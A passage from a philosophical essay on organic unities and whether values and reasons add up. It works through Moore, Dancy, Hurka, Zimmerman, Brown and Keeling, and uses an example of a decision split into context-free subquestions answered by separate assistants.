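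Someone who thinks that nobody deserves to suffer will reject the +5. The philosopher Sven Danielsson has a version of the example that even opponents of retribution can accept. Suppose that Alf and Beth are equally capable of committing the same crime. It seems less bad if Alf commits it and is punished than if Beth commits it and Alf is punished. But both situations contain a crime worth −10 and a punishment worth −3, so addition gives −13 both times. A strict hedonistic utilitarian could reply that punishing the innocent is worse only because of its effects, but most people will find that hard to accept. I think this makes Danielsson's version a better argument for Moore's principle than Moore's own.

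Moore treats compassion in a similar way. Suppose a passer-by sees the neighbour's fear and feels sorry for her. If the fear is worth −4, the passer-by's sadness −1 and their combination +2, the total is −3, slightly better than the −4 if nobody had cared. Moore thinks that real suffering always keeps such totals below zero, so he rejects the argument that God might allow suffering so that people can feel compassion. Imaginary suffering doesn't lower the total, so he can count our response to King Lear's misfortunes as a great good.

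### Ben's pleasure, worked out twice

Moore remarks in *The Ideal* that we do not think a villain's successful hatred any less vile because he takes keen delight in it, and the same could be said of Ben. Yet +2 for Ben's pleasure and −4 for the neighbour's distress add up to −2, which is better than the distress alone. *Organic Unities* raises this odd result, which we saw earlier, against anyone who adds up the parts.

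Moore's solution is to leave both figures alone and add a further one for the whole that consists of Ben's being pleased at the neighbour's distress. (He actually thought that pleasure has very little value, so +2 is generous, but the method is the same with a smaller number.)

On the rival account, the pleasure itself changes value. Ben's pleasure would have been good if he had been enjoying a joke, but it is bad because he is enjoying someone's fear. Kant held that happiness is good only when a person with a good will has it. Christine Korsgaard and Dancy, among others, have defended the general idea that a part's value can depend on the whole it belongs to.

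| | Moore | Dancy |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's pleasure | +2 | −2 |
| The neighbour's distress | −4 | −4 |
| The two together, as a whole | −4 | (no separate figure) |
| Total | −6 | −6 |

Both accounts can also explain why more enjoyment would make the outing worse. If Ben enjoys himself twice as much, Moore can say the pleasure is worth +4 and the whole −8, while Dancy can say the pleasure is worth −4. Either way, the total falls to −8.

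The totals agree here because of how the figures were chosen, but Hurka points out that the two accounts can always be made to agree. His example is two things that would each be worth 5 alone but are worth 15 together. Moore can say that each is still worth 5 and that the whole adds another 5. A defender of the other account can say that one of them has risen in value from 5 to 10.

In every case, we can subtract what the parts would be worth on their own from the total that seems right. Moore assigns the remainder to the whole, and his opponent divides it among the parts. Both reach the same total, so no judgment about how good or bad a complete situation is can decide between the two accounts.

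Dancy's own version is a little more complicated than the table suggests. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, explains that Dancy also thinks a part may contribute less to a whole than the value it has there, so even the corrected figures need not add up. But one can accept that parts change value without accepting this further claim.

### Deserved pain, Venice and whooping cranes

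The accounts can give the same totals but locate the value in different places, and Hurka argues that this sometimes makes one of them fit our attitudes better. In the case of the punished crime, we could reach −8 without a separate figure for the whole by saying that the pain has changed from −3 to +2. But then the pain is simply good, and we ought to be simply pleased about it. Hurka thinks the best response to deserved suffering is sombre, a mixture of satisfaction that justice is being done and regret that someone is in pain. Moore's account makes sense of the regret, because the pain is still worth −3.

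In other cases the rival account fits better. Derek Parfit suggested that if someone works to preserve Venice, and Venice survives after his death because of his efforts, his life has gone better than if the city had been destroyed. Moore would have to place the extra value in a whole made up of the man's work, the city's later survival and the causal connection between them. It is much more natural to say that the man's life and work were themselves more valuable.

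Hurka's other example is the view that whooping cranes are valuable but that no number of them could make up for the absence of humanity. The obvious explanation is that each additional crane is worth less than the one before. On Moore's account, every crane is worth the same, but the group as a whole has a negative value that grows at just the right rate to keep the total below a limit. Hurka calls this hopelessly artificial, and it is hard to disagree.

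Applying Hurka's method to Ben seems to support Dancy. On Moore's view, Ben's pleasure has a value of +2. That implies there is something in it to be glad about, however much the rest of the situation outweighs it, but most of us feel no such gladness.

Lemos's argument about the wicked man would help Moore here, since it implies that even undeserved pleasure is good. But *Value Invariabilism and Two Distinctions in Value* argues, much as Hooker did, that our indignation at such pleasure makes better sense if the pleasure is good for the vicious person but not good simply. That seems right, because we can resent Ben's pleasure without thinking that it makes the world in any way better.

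Dancy's account has its own difficulty, which Mark Schroeder, drawing on Campbell Brown, describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*. When someone enjoys another person's pain, the account has to explain why the pleasure has become bad rather than the pain becoming worse. In Ben's case, leaving the pleasure at +2 and changing the distress from −4 to −8 would also give −6. Moore does not have to choose between these explanations, because he attributes the extra badness to the whole.

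Dancy can answer that Ben's pleasure is about the distress while the distress is not about his pleasure, and that the neighbour's fear feels the same to her whether or not he enjoys it. This is a good answer in Ben's case, but it will not help where neither part is about the other.

### Values, reasons and kitchen scales

In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy argues for his own account over Moore's by appealing to an essential link between values and reasons. Roughly, if something is good, there is a reason to want it, protect it or welcome it. So if reasons depend on context, as Dancy believes, it would be strange if value did not.

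Moore's account is hard to reconcile with this link. If Ben's pleasure is worth +2, someone should have at least a small reason to welcome it, and it is hard to see what that reason could be. Bare awareness raises the opposite problem, because it is worth next to nothing in itself, but someone standing in front of a great painting has an excellent reason to stay awake. Moore made a similar point in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, where he wrote that a thing's existence can be far more desirable in some circumstances than in others, although its intrinsic value is the same in both.

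Moore's defenders can say that the reason to stay awake comes from the value of the whole experience. That deals with the painting, but it does not explain what reason there is to welcome Ben's pleasure.

Campbell Brown defends Moore in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007). He starts from two principles, which Fletcher states as follows:

- Invariabilism: a thing has the same intrinsic value in every context in which it appears.
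- Additivism: the intrinsic value of a whole made up of two parts that do not overlap equals the sum of the intrinsic values of those parts.

Together, additivism and invariabilism imply atomism about value. According to the TLS review of his book, Dancy calls this view the "kitchen-scales model" because it treats the weight of good like the weight of food. If Ben's pleasure is always worth +2 and the neighbour's distress is always worth −4, and the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, then the two together must be worth −2. Brown thinks atomism is absurd and that one of the principles must therefore be rejected. Moore rejects additivism, and Dancy rejects invariabilism.

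Brown sides with Moore for two reasons. One is that Dancy's account multiplies values needlessly. On that account, Ben's pleasure has one value considered by itself and another considered as part of the outing, and Brown thinks we have no use for the second. The other is that keeping values fixed preserves a necessary connection between values and reasons, which Dancy himself accepts.

Both sides appeal to a connection between values and reasons. To decide whether to prevent Ben's outing, we need only compare −6 with the value of what would happen otherwise. We do not also need to know whether the pleasure's share was +2 or −2, which helps explain why someone might find the value of a part within a whole redundant. Dancy's appeal has more force when we ask what attitude to take to the pleasure itself.

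Fletcher replies to the charge of needless values with an example. A man takes pleasure in believing that a colleague admires him. The pleasure is worth +5, and the colleague's actual attitude is worth +5 if it is admiration, 0 if it is indifference and −5 if it is loathing. Moore's sympathisers might say that the pleasure together with real admiration is worth +20, with indifference +3, and with loathing −10. Neither account is simpler, because Moore's sympathisers keep a single value for the pleasure but need to evaluate three different wholes, while Dancy evaluates one pleasure in three contexts.

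Fletcher adds that Moore's side may have to misdescribe what we are judging. If we learn that a punished man was innocent, we change our minds about his punishment. It does not feel as though we keep our opinion of it and form a new one about some larger object. This is a reasonable point in Dancy's favour, though Moore could reply that people speak loosely about such things. Fletcher claims only that the case for Moore over Dancy is unproven, and he seems to be right on the question of simplicity.

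### Is it good that Ben is pleased?

Moore and Dancy both accept that the values of the parts, judged in isolation, do not add up to the value of the whole. Zimmerman doubts this. He imagines that John is pleased at Mary's pain and agrees that this is bad, say −10. If John's being pleased is worth +5 and nothing else in the situation has any value, Moore has to add −15 for the whole itself to get −10. Mary's pain cannot supply the missing badness, because John's malicious pleasure would still be bad if he were wrong in thinking that she is in pain. Ben's outing would likewise be nasty if the neighbour were only pretending to be afraid.

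We may have overlooked a bad part of the situation, perhaps John's having an inappropriate emotion or the relation between his pleasure and her pain. W. D. Ross had already objected to counting relations as parts. He thought it unfair to call the presence of the parts together a further part and then claim that the whole is the sum of its parts after all. Zimmerman thinks the matter is less clear for states and events than for ordinary objects, but his own proposal is different.

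Zimmerman suggests that the bare fact that John is pleased has no value at all, whether good, bad or neutral. The description contains too little to evaluate, since it fits both an innocent pleasure and a malicious one. He calls such states evaluatively inadequate.

He supports this by arguing that it is fitting to favour a good state for its own sake, but that when someone enjoys another person's pain, there is nothing that it is fitting to favour. So John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, his being pleased has no value, and there is no difference in value left to explain by an organic unity.

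If pleasure considered by itself seems obviously good, Zimmerman argues, that is probably because we are imagining someone who is *just* pleased, in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. That state may well be good, but it is not part of John's malicious pleasure, which is inappropriate. An assistant that returned +2 for "someone's pleasure" may have scored that state instead of a part of John's pleasure.

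Lemos objects that it is surely better that John is pleased than that Jane is in pain, which would make no sense if neither state had any value. Zimmerman replies that if John is pleased, he must be pleased in some more specific way that does have value, and the same goes for Jane's pain. He says we prefer one to the other for the sake of these more specific states. The reply works if all pleasure is good, as in the simple hedonism he is discussing there. It is less convincing if John's pleasure might be malicious, because then the preference could be a mistake.

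Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, also argues that some supposed organic unities disappear when we describe the parts more fully. He discusses the view that pleasure and worthwhile activity are each worth little alone but are very good for a person together. Someone who reads poetry without enjoying it, while enjoying a piece of chocolate, has both pleasure and a worthwhile activity. But they lack the special value that was supposed to come from combining the two, because their pleasure isn't *in the poetry*. So the valuable part is pleasure that suits its object, and once we count it that way, the value of the whole may be no more than the sum of the values of its parts.

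Pity is a harder case for Zimmerman than malicious pleasure. When Jane is pained at Mary's pain, many people think that her compassion is good but her own pain is still bad, so he can't answer them by saying that the pain has no value. He accepts their view for the sake of argument. He thinks the value of the compassion could still be the sum of the values of its parts, if those parts include Jane's having an appropriate emotion and this is good enough to outweigh her pain. He admits that he has no argument that it is good enough, but he knows of no good reason to deny it.

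These proposals might still allow us to add up the values of the parts, but like Crisp's appeal to the virtues, they do not allow us to answer each question without context. Nobody can tell whether Jane's emotion is appropriate, or whether a pleasure suits its object, without knowing what the emotion or pleasure is about.

Zimmerman ends by wondering whether the dispute matters much, since people on both sides usually agree about the wholes. He may be right when someone starts from a whole and asks how its value arises, but the dispute matters more to someone who has only the parts and is trying to work out the whole's value.

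### Two paintings and a piece of music

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that, other things being equal, it is better to combine two different goods than two similar ones. Suppose looking at a certain painting is slightly better than listening to a certain piece of music, but you have already looked at another painting almost exactly like it. The music now seems the better addition, because a painting and a piece of music offer more variety than two similar paintings.

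As *Organic Unities* notes, critics can reply that variety is useful for preventing boredom rather than good in itself. This is plausible for a life in which every day is the same, but less so for an afternoon with two paintings, where there is hardly time to get bored.

If Chisholm is right, adding the same thing to each of two others can reverse which is better. Here the first painting is better than the music, but the first painting with the second is worse than the music with the second. Length doesn't work this way. If one plank is longer than another, it is still longer after you attach the same third plank to each. No fixed values can represent this reversal by addition. If the first painting is worth 5 and the music 4, adding the second painting's value to both leaves the first painting's total higher, whatever that value is.

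Letting the figures change does not seem to save addition for Dancy's side. Perhaps the music becomes more valuable in the company of a painting, and rises from 4 to 6. But one could just as well say that the second painting gains value from the music, or loses value next to a painting that resembles it. If the second painting changes, the first painting can still be worth more than the music even when the music makes the better pair, so the comparison with planks fails again. The only reason to raise the music's value seems to be the wish to make value behave like length.

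Danielsson's example makes this problem worse. To preserve the comparison, one would have to say that a criminal's punishment makes the crime itself less bad. It is far more plausible that the crime is just as bad as before and the punishment is less bad because the right person suffers it.

If we try to avoid the problem by giving values only to things that actually exist or happen, there may be too few combinations to show that value adds up. Suppose that a poem, a song and a painting exist, and that the only combination is the poem with the song. The combination ranks best, followed by the painting, the poem and then the song. The values 3, 2.5, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and the combination's value is the sum of the poem's and the song's. But the values 10, 2.5, 2 and 1 fit the ranking equally well, and they make the combination worth more than that sum.

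So letting parts change value does not by itself give us a scale on which value can be added like length. We can always choose figures that produce the total we want, as in the table for Ben, but that is no evidence that we have measured anything. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) argues that when it matters whether value is additive depends on how we divide wholes into parts.

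### What went wrong with the +2?

Suppose that Ana wants to know only how good or bad the outing would be. One assistant tells her that pleasure is worth +2, and another tells her that distress is worth −4. On Moore's account both may be right. They considered each thing in isolation, as his test requires, and learning about Ben and the neighbour would give them no reason to change their answers. But nobody asked about Ben's being pleased at the neighbour's distress, which is worth a further −4. Better assistants would not have prevented this omission, because the mistake was in the choice of subquestions.

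On Dancy's account, the list is complete but the +2 is wrong, because Ben's pleasure is worth −2. The assistant could not have known this without being told what Ben was enjoying. A follower of Dancy who reviewed the answers knowing the whole case would have to correct that figure, whereas a follower of Moore would keep both figures and add a third.

If Ana only wants the right total, she can get it either by asking about the combination or by telling the assistant what the pleasure is in. The difference matters more for Ought's hope that people will endorse every step in a long chain of reasoning. If Moore is right, a person who knows the case fully could endorse every answer in the chain and still get the wrong verdict because of a question that nobody asked. If Dancy is right, that same person would refuse to endorse one of the answers. On Zimmerman's view, an assistant who is asked how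 good it is that someone is pleased should find out what he is pleased about before giving a figure.

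## When must a verdict built from separate answers go wrong?

Dancy and Moore both reject the total in Ana's case. To find out which procedures must produce wrong totals, we first need to specify Ana's procedure exactly.

### Weights and a threshold

Ana's procedure is an instance of the additive model. Someone lists the features of an act that matter and gives each a weight, positive if the feature counts for the act and negative if it counts against. The act is right if the weights of the features that are present add up to more than some threshold. In symbols, the act is right when

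w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

where each w is the weight of a feature, each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and t is the threshold. Ana's weights were +3, +2 and −4, and her threshold was zero.

The model is popular for good reasons. One is that addition easily explains how reasons too weak on their own can be strong enough together. In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Nair imagines a cinema and a restaurant on the far side of a toll bridge. Suppose the toll counts 25 against crossing, while the film counts 20 in favour and the restaurant 15. Neither the film nor the meal alone is worth the toll, but together they come to 35, so you should cross.

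Addition works only if the features are separable. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling explains that reasons are separable if they do not interfere with one another. Whether a feature gives a reason, and how strong that reason is, must not depend on which other reasons there are. A context-free subquestion, such as how much a promise counts, therefore makes sense only if nothing left out of the question would change the answer.

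A weaker requirement concerns only the direction of a change's effect, not its size. If changing one feature improves one situation, the same change must improve every other situation too. Rain fails this test because it spoils a picnic but ends a drought. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that this weaker requirement is the important one and that the numbers are derived from it. Given some technical assumptions, if each change always works in the same direction, we can assign each feature a number so that the numbers add up to the situation's value.

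### What two drownings can tell us

Philosophers often test how much a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels 1975) gives a famous example. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head under if necessary.

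Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith. Since Smith killed a child and Jones only let one die, he concludes that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. He infers that a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who withholds treatment for the same reasons.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked the inference from Rachels's bathtub cases to euthanasia in hospitals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan argues that this inference assumes that a feature which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. He thinks this assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. A single well-matched pair will reveal the weight of killing if that weight is fixed,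 but if it depends on the circumstances, Rachels's pair shows only how much killing matters when men want a child dead for money.

Kagan points out that there could be an equally well-matched pair of cases in which the killing seems far worse. Suppose Ana is rushing five injured people to hospital. In one version she drives past a sixth person dying at the roadside, and in the other she drives over a person lying in the road. Many people think the second is much worse. If Rachels's way of arguing were valid, his pair would prove that killing is no worse than letting die, and this pair would prove that it is. Kagan also asks why we should add the effects of different features when we could multiply them. If we multiplied them, one feature with a value of zero would hide the effects of all the others.

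Other critics doubt the drowning cases themselves. Scott Hill argues that the cases are not really alike, because Jones could choose between killing the child and letting him die, while Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Hill thinks a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm suggests that if killing one of the two men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

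Warren Quinn's reply seems the most helpful, because it accepts Rachels's judgment about the two men. Quinn thinks it takes much more to justify killing someone than to justify letting someone die, but that the two may be equally bad when unjustified. Neither Smith nor Jones had any justification, so the difference does not affect their cases. Ana has a fairly good reason to hurry, which may justify driving past someone but not driving over someone.

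Kagan argues against the assumption that a feature which makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none anywhere. His argument does not prove that killing is worse than letting die. An assistant who has to say how much worse killing is than letting die might well think of Smith and Jones and answer zero. That may be right for the bathroom case, but the additive model would then use zero in the hospital case as well.

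### The bomb with two switches

The errors so far have come from using a weight in the wrong place, but the additive model cannot reproduce some patterns of verdicts with any weights. In Keeling's example, a bomb will destroy all life on Earth if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are currently up. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different one at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them succeeds, but not if both do, because the switches will then match again.

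Let L be the weight of the London villain's success, C the weight of the Chicago villain's success and t the threshold. The additive model has to satisfy four conditions:

- Neither villain succeeds: the total is 0, which must not be above t.
- Only the London villain succeeds: L must be above t.
- Only the Chicago villain succeeds: C must be above t.
- Both succeed: L + C must not be above t.

Adding the second and third conditions tells us that L + C is more than 2t. Adding the first and fourth tells us that L + C is at most 2t. Both cannot be true, so no weights and no threshold will do. (Keeling scores an absent feature as −1 instead of 0 and sets the threshold at zero, but the contradiction arises in the same way.)

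This can also be seen by drawing the four cases as the corners of a square, with the two cases for panic at opposite corners. The additive model requires a straight line with both cases for panic on one side and the other two cases on the other, and no straight line separates opposite corners in this way. Keeling mentions that machine learning researchers have long known about this problem.

The philosopher John Horty gives a more everyday example. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but the two together may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat less of a burden. In Keeling's version, you ought to run if it is both hot and raining or if it is neither, and the same kind of proof shows that no weights will give these verdicts. But Horty himself claims less than this. If heat and rain together are still enough to keep you at home, the additive model can give the right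 verdict in all four cases while getting the strength of the reasons wrong. It gets a verdict wrong only if the combination is pleasant enough that you ought to run.

Nair has a firmer example about belief, which relies on probability theory rather than on intuitions about running. John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely at the same party. Suppose there is a 40% chance that only John will come to a party, a 40% chance that only Bill will, a 5% chance that both will and a 15% chance that neither will. The chance that exactly one of them comes is then 80%. Learning that John is coming raises it to about 89%, and so does learning that Bill is coming. Learning both lowers it to zero. Two facts that each support a conclusion can therefore refute it together.

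Defenders of addition can say that these examples list the wrong reasons. Our reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and the villains matter only because of their effect on the bomb. Keeling accepts this as a reasonable answer. Nair likewise thinks the most promising approach is to distinguish derived from underived reasons. Addition might then hold for underived reasons even though it fails for derived ones.

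This may save addition as a theory of reasons, but not a procedure like Ana's. One assistant can easily say how bad an explosion would be, but someone still has to work out whether the bomb will go off, and they cannot do that by scoring each villain separately and adding the scores.

### When one reason is enough and when it takes two

Keeling's main argument concerns more ordinary cases. Suppose you promised your grandmother you would give money to homeless people if you could afford it, and you pass someone who needs it. You ought to give if you promised or if it would be kind. In other cases, one reason is not enough. Suppose you are meeting a secret agent in a pub, and you know only that she will wear a grey trenchcoat and a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament badge. You ought to believe the woman in the corner is the agent only if she has both the coat and the badge.

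In Keeling's version of the model, a feature with weight w contributes +w when present and −w when absent, and the threshold is zero. If only the first of two features is present, the total is w₁ − w₂. If only the second is present, the total is w₂ − w₁, the same number with the opposite sign. In an "either" case both totals have to pass, which can happen only if both are zero and zero counts as a pass. In a "both" case both totals have to fail, which can happen only if both are zero and zero counts as a fail. The model has to count zero as one or the other, so it cannot handle both kinds of case.

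The natural reply is to let the threshold vary from case to case, which removes the problem mathematically. If absent features again score zero and each feature has a weight of 10, either feature is enough when the threshold is 5, and both are needed when it is 15.

Keeling objects that something has to determine the threshold, and that it cannot be the weights, since these are the same in the two kinds of case. Saying that the threshold is high because the case is a "both" case would be circular, because that only restates which verdicts are correct. Ranking the features by importance does not help either. A witness who saw only one of two defendants enter a bank before a robbery ought to answer no if asked whether she saw both enter, and yes if asked whether she saw at least one enter, although what she saw is the same. One could leave the threshold to judgment, but Keeling thinks the judgment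 would then either follow a principle, which its defenders ought to state, or be arbitrary.

Other repairs that keep the threshold at zero have similar problems. Adding a constant to every total works only if the constant is positive in "either" cases and negative in "both" cases. Scoring absent features as zero handles "either" cases but not "both" cases. Replacing each exact weight with a range, such as 0.5 to 1, handles only "both" cases if the total must pass for every choice of weights within the ranges, and only "either" cases if one passing choice is enough.

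The dilemma seems less damaging than Keeling suggests, because there is often an ordinary reason on the other side that does the work of a threshold. Nair's toll bridge is a "both" case, since it takes the film and the meal together to justify a toll of 25. If the toll falls to 10, it becomes an "either" case, though nothing about the film or the meal has changed. Keeling's proof assumes that all other considerations balance out, which excludes the toll. But anyone deciding whether to cross the bridge would think of the toll, so there is nothing suspicious about including it. (Chris Tucker, whom Keeling cites, defends a more elaborate kind of weighing that uses two scales.)

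The witness case is harder to handle this way, because the difference lies in what the lawyer asked. We can set a different threshold for each question, but then someone has to know which one the lawyer asked. That may be acceptable in a theory of reasons, but in a procedure that assembles a verdict from separate answers, it means that whoever sets the threshold has to look at the case. Even looking at the case would not help with the bomb, because the proof rules out every threshold.

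### How large is the interaction?

We can measure how far a case departs from addition by comparing all four combinations of two features. The figures below show the value of Ben's outing. If he enjoys himself and nobody is distressed, his pleasure is innocent.

| | Neighbour not distressed | Neighbour distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ben not pleased | 0 | −4 |
| Ben pleased | +2 | −6 |

Pleasure alone contributes +2 and distress alone contributes −4, so adding them gives −2 for the two together. The actual value is −6. The interaction is the difference between the actual value and this sum, −6 − (−2) = −4.

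Moore and Dancy explain this −4 differently, but anyone who accepts the four figures has to accept the interaction.

The size of an interaction depends on the figures, though, and people may doubt that value comes in exact amounts. Perhaps all we can really say is which situations are better than which. In that case, we may replace the figures with any others that keep the same order. Moore's example of beauty shows how much difference this can make:

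| | Original figures | New figures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither beauty nor consciousness | 0 | 0 |
| Beauty alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Consciousness alone | 1 | 2 |
| Consciousness of beauty | 10 | 3 |

With the original figures, the interaction is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. The new figures put the four situations in the same order, but now the interaction is 3 − (1 + 2) = 0. If only the order means anything, there is no organic unity here. To resist this conclusion, Moore has to say that consciousness of beauty is better than the other three situations by a large amount, not merely that it is the best.

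Ben's case is different, because no rescaling that keeps the order can remove a change of valence. His pleasure raises the total from 0 to +2 when the neighbour is not distressed, but lowers it from −4 to −6 when she is. Any new figures that keep the order will also have the first change going up and the second going down. If value were additive, Ben's pleasure would change the total by the same amount both times, so the changes could not go in opposite directions. Brown makes the corresponding point about separability, which also depends only on the order and so is unaffected by any such rescaling.

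Changing the scale therefore removes some organic unities, but it never removes a change of valence. Rescaling is also less useful than the example of beauty suggests, because we have to rescale everything at once. Suppose a museum visit offers consciousness of beauty but requires us to give up something worth 5. On the original scale the visit is worthwhile, because consciousness of beauty is worth 10. On the new scale it is worth only 3, so what we give up must now be worth less than 3. Each further comparison restricts the new figures again, and eventually there may be no figures that satisfy all the restrictions.

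An interaction also need not change the verdict. In the example of whether Ana should drive Ben, with the promise still at +3, addition gives +1, as before. The interaction of −4 brings this down to −3, so the verdict changes. But if the trip would also deliver urgent medicine, which counts +10 in its favour, addition gives +11 and the correct total is +7. Addition is still wrong by 4, but both totals favour going, so the verdict stays the same.

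An interaction between features changes the verdict when it moves the total towards the threshold by more than the margin, which is the distance between the sum of the separate answers and the threshold. Procedures like Ana's are therefore safest when the margin is large and least reliable in close cases, which are often the ones people want help with. People can calculate the margin from the separate answers, but not the interaction, so they cannot tell from those answers alone whether the verdict is safe. Having many features makes this harder, because ten features form 45 pairs. Their interactions may cancel out, but if each pair contributed −0.5, the sum would be wrong by 22.5.

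### Can better features make the interaction disappear?

Schwarz thinks that whenever value seems not to add up, we have left out something that matters. He likes cycling and he likes listening to music, but he dislikes doing both at once. He says this is because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing.

He says the same about an example that Brown takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie and that goes back to Kant. Suppose happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if he is vicious. A virtuous person's happiness is worth 6 and his unhappiness 4, while a vicious person's unhappiness is worth 2 and his happiness 0. Happiness changes valence here, so no rescaling will remove the interaction. But we can divide the same four situations differently, by asking whether the person is virtuous and whether he gets what he deserves. Virtue then always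 adds 4 and getting what one deserves always adds 2, so the two factors no longer interact. A virtuous and happy person gets both, which makes 6, and a vicious and unhappy person gets only the second, which makes 2.

Not every pattern allows this. Oddie considers the view that a virtuous person's happiness is better than the other three situations and that those three are equally good. Suppose we describe the four situations by two new yes-or-no features, so that the best situation has both. Having only the first feature is then as good as having neither, but having both is better than having only the second. So whichever two features we choose, the first adds value only when the second is present.

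Schwarz's last resort is to treat the complete situation as a single feature with a single value. Addition is then trivially correct, but there are no longer separate features to judge. Even in the successful example, the new division requires an assistant to know more before it can answer a question. It can find out whether someone is happy without knowing whether he is virtuous, but it must know both to find out whether he is getting what he deserves.

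Brown goes further and argues that additivity often rules out nothing. He is discussing claims about the world, such as "he is happy", and he counts the weaker claims that follow from a claim as its parts. These parts can overlap, and we must not count an overlap twice. If we did, the value of "he is happy" would have to be twice itself, and therefore zero, because "he is happy" means the same as "he is happy and he is happy". "He is happy" and "he is virtuous" also overlap, since "he is happy or virtuous" follows from each of them.

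If we add only parts that don't overlap, Brown shows that we can always find values for the parts that produce whatever values we want for the wholes. The smallest parts are claims that exclude just one possibility. For Kant's example, his method gives these figures:

| Situation | Value of the situation | Value of the claim that it is not the case |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
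| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

If someone is virtuous and happy, the other three situations do not hold, so we add the last three figures in the right-hand column and get 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other rows work the same way. So additivity, in Brown's sense, is compatible with a view that seemed a clear counterexample to it.

Brown concludes that additivity is a real constraint only when the parts can exist on their own. A painter can cut a canvas into quarters and hang one by itself, so the value of that quarter matters. Brown thinks additivity is significant but implausible here, since a painting may be good because of a contrast between its two halves that neither half contains. The claim that you will either win the lottery or be killed, however, cannot be true on its own. It is true because you win, because you are killed, or both, and you care which. Nothing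 practical depends on the value of the bare claim, so we may give it any value that makes additivity hold.

Schwarz, in *On Brown on the composition of value*, replies that we can rely on our judgments about particular pros and cons as well as our judgments about whole situations. He adds that if two situations are equally good, the claim that one or the other obtains should be just as good as each of them. Brown's figures violate this because they make a claim's value depend on how many possibilities it excludes.

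Brown's result does little to help Ana's assistants anyway, because we had to know what all four situations were worth before we could calculate the right-hand column, and Ana needed to work from the parts to the whole. Brown acknowledges that he is asking only whether suitable figures exist, and he thinks it very implausible that the values of the smallest parts explain the values of the wholes. An assistant asked how good it is that someone is not both vicious and happy would have no reason to answer +4.

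### Free and forced promises

Most of these difficulties concern addition, but there are other ways to combine answers. A simple rule that works for the bomb is to panic if exactly one of the two answers is yes. A rule that works for Ben's outing is to add up the figures and subtract 4 if there is both pleasure and distress. A person could also read the answers and use her judgment. Whether any method of recombination can succeed depends on what the subanswers leave out.

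Suppose Ana has promised to give Ben £500. In one case she promised freely, and in another she promised because he threatened her. The designer of the procedure asks two subquestions: how much a promise counts in favour of keeping it, and how much a £500 cost to someone counts against an act. The assistants, who know nothing else, answer +3 and −2 in both cases. Ana ought to pay in the first case but not in the second.

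A formula that uses only +3 and −2 will give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is true however the formula combines the two numbers. Even a wise judge who sees only those two answers will have the same problem, because she cannot tell which case she is judging. Choosing at random does not solve it. If she tells Ana to pay with a probability of 70%, she will be right about the free promise 70% of the time and about the forced one 30% of the time.

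If two cases have the same subanswers but deserve different verdicts, no method that combines only the subanswers can be right about both. This holds whether or not the method follows a rule, a matter on which Berker has challenged particularists. It also explains two earlier examples. The witness who saw one defendant has the same facts to report whichever question the lawyer asks. In Danielsson's two situations, Alf is punished either for his own crime or for Beth's, but the crime is equally bad in both, and so is the punishment.

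The result does not show how often the procedure will fail. If only one promise in a thousand is forced, a judge who assumes that every promise is free will nearly always be right. But she will misjudge the people who promised under threat, and she will have no way of knowing when she is doing so.

Conversely, if any two cases that deserve different verdicts also differ in at least one subanswer, then some correct method of recombination exists. One could in principle write a table with a row for every possible list of subanswers and enter in each row the verdict that all cases with that list deserve. Because each combination has its own row, the table can accommodate reasons that change valence and wholes that differ from the sum of their parts. But it may be impractically long. Ten yes-or-no subquestions need 1,024 rows and thirty need more than a billion, and someone has to know the right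 verdict for each row. A shorter rule may exist, but it is not guaranteed.

Whether subanswers preserve the relevant facts depends largely on whether they are evaluative or descriptive. An evaluative answer, such as "This counts +3 in favour", gives the assistant's conclusion and omits the facts that led to it. A descriptive answer, such as "Ana promised because Ben threatened her", leaves someone else to decide what follows. An assistant who reads the messages between Ana and Ben can find out whether he threatened her without knowing what the money is for or what else Ana could do with it, but might need to know all of that to say how much the promise counts.

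Descriptive answers would have prevented the mistake in Ana's original case. If the three assistants had reported that Ana had promised to drive Ben to the neighbour's house, that Ben would enjoy frightening the neighbour and that she would be terrified, hardly anyone reading their reports would have told Ana to go. Someone would still have had to evaluate the case, but only after seeing the three facts together.

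The distinction is not always sharp. "The purpose of the trip is cruel" both describes the trip and criticises it. Evaluative answers can also be safe if the assistant has seen enough of the case, or if the reason never changes, such as inflicting suffering for fun. And descriptive answers can omit what matters. "Someone will be pleased" and "someone will be frightened" are both true of Ben's outing, but they would be just as true of an evening when Ben enjoys a film while a stranger across town is afraid of a thunderstorm. They leave out that Ben is pleased because the neighbour is frightened. An assistant who looks only at Ben's pleasure, or only at the neighbour's fear, cannot report that connection, so someone has to ask about the two together.

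## Can the subquestions be made to carry the context they need?

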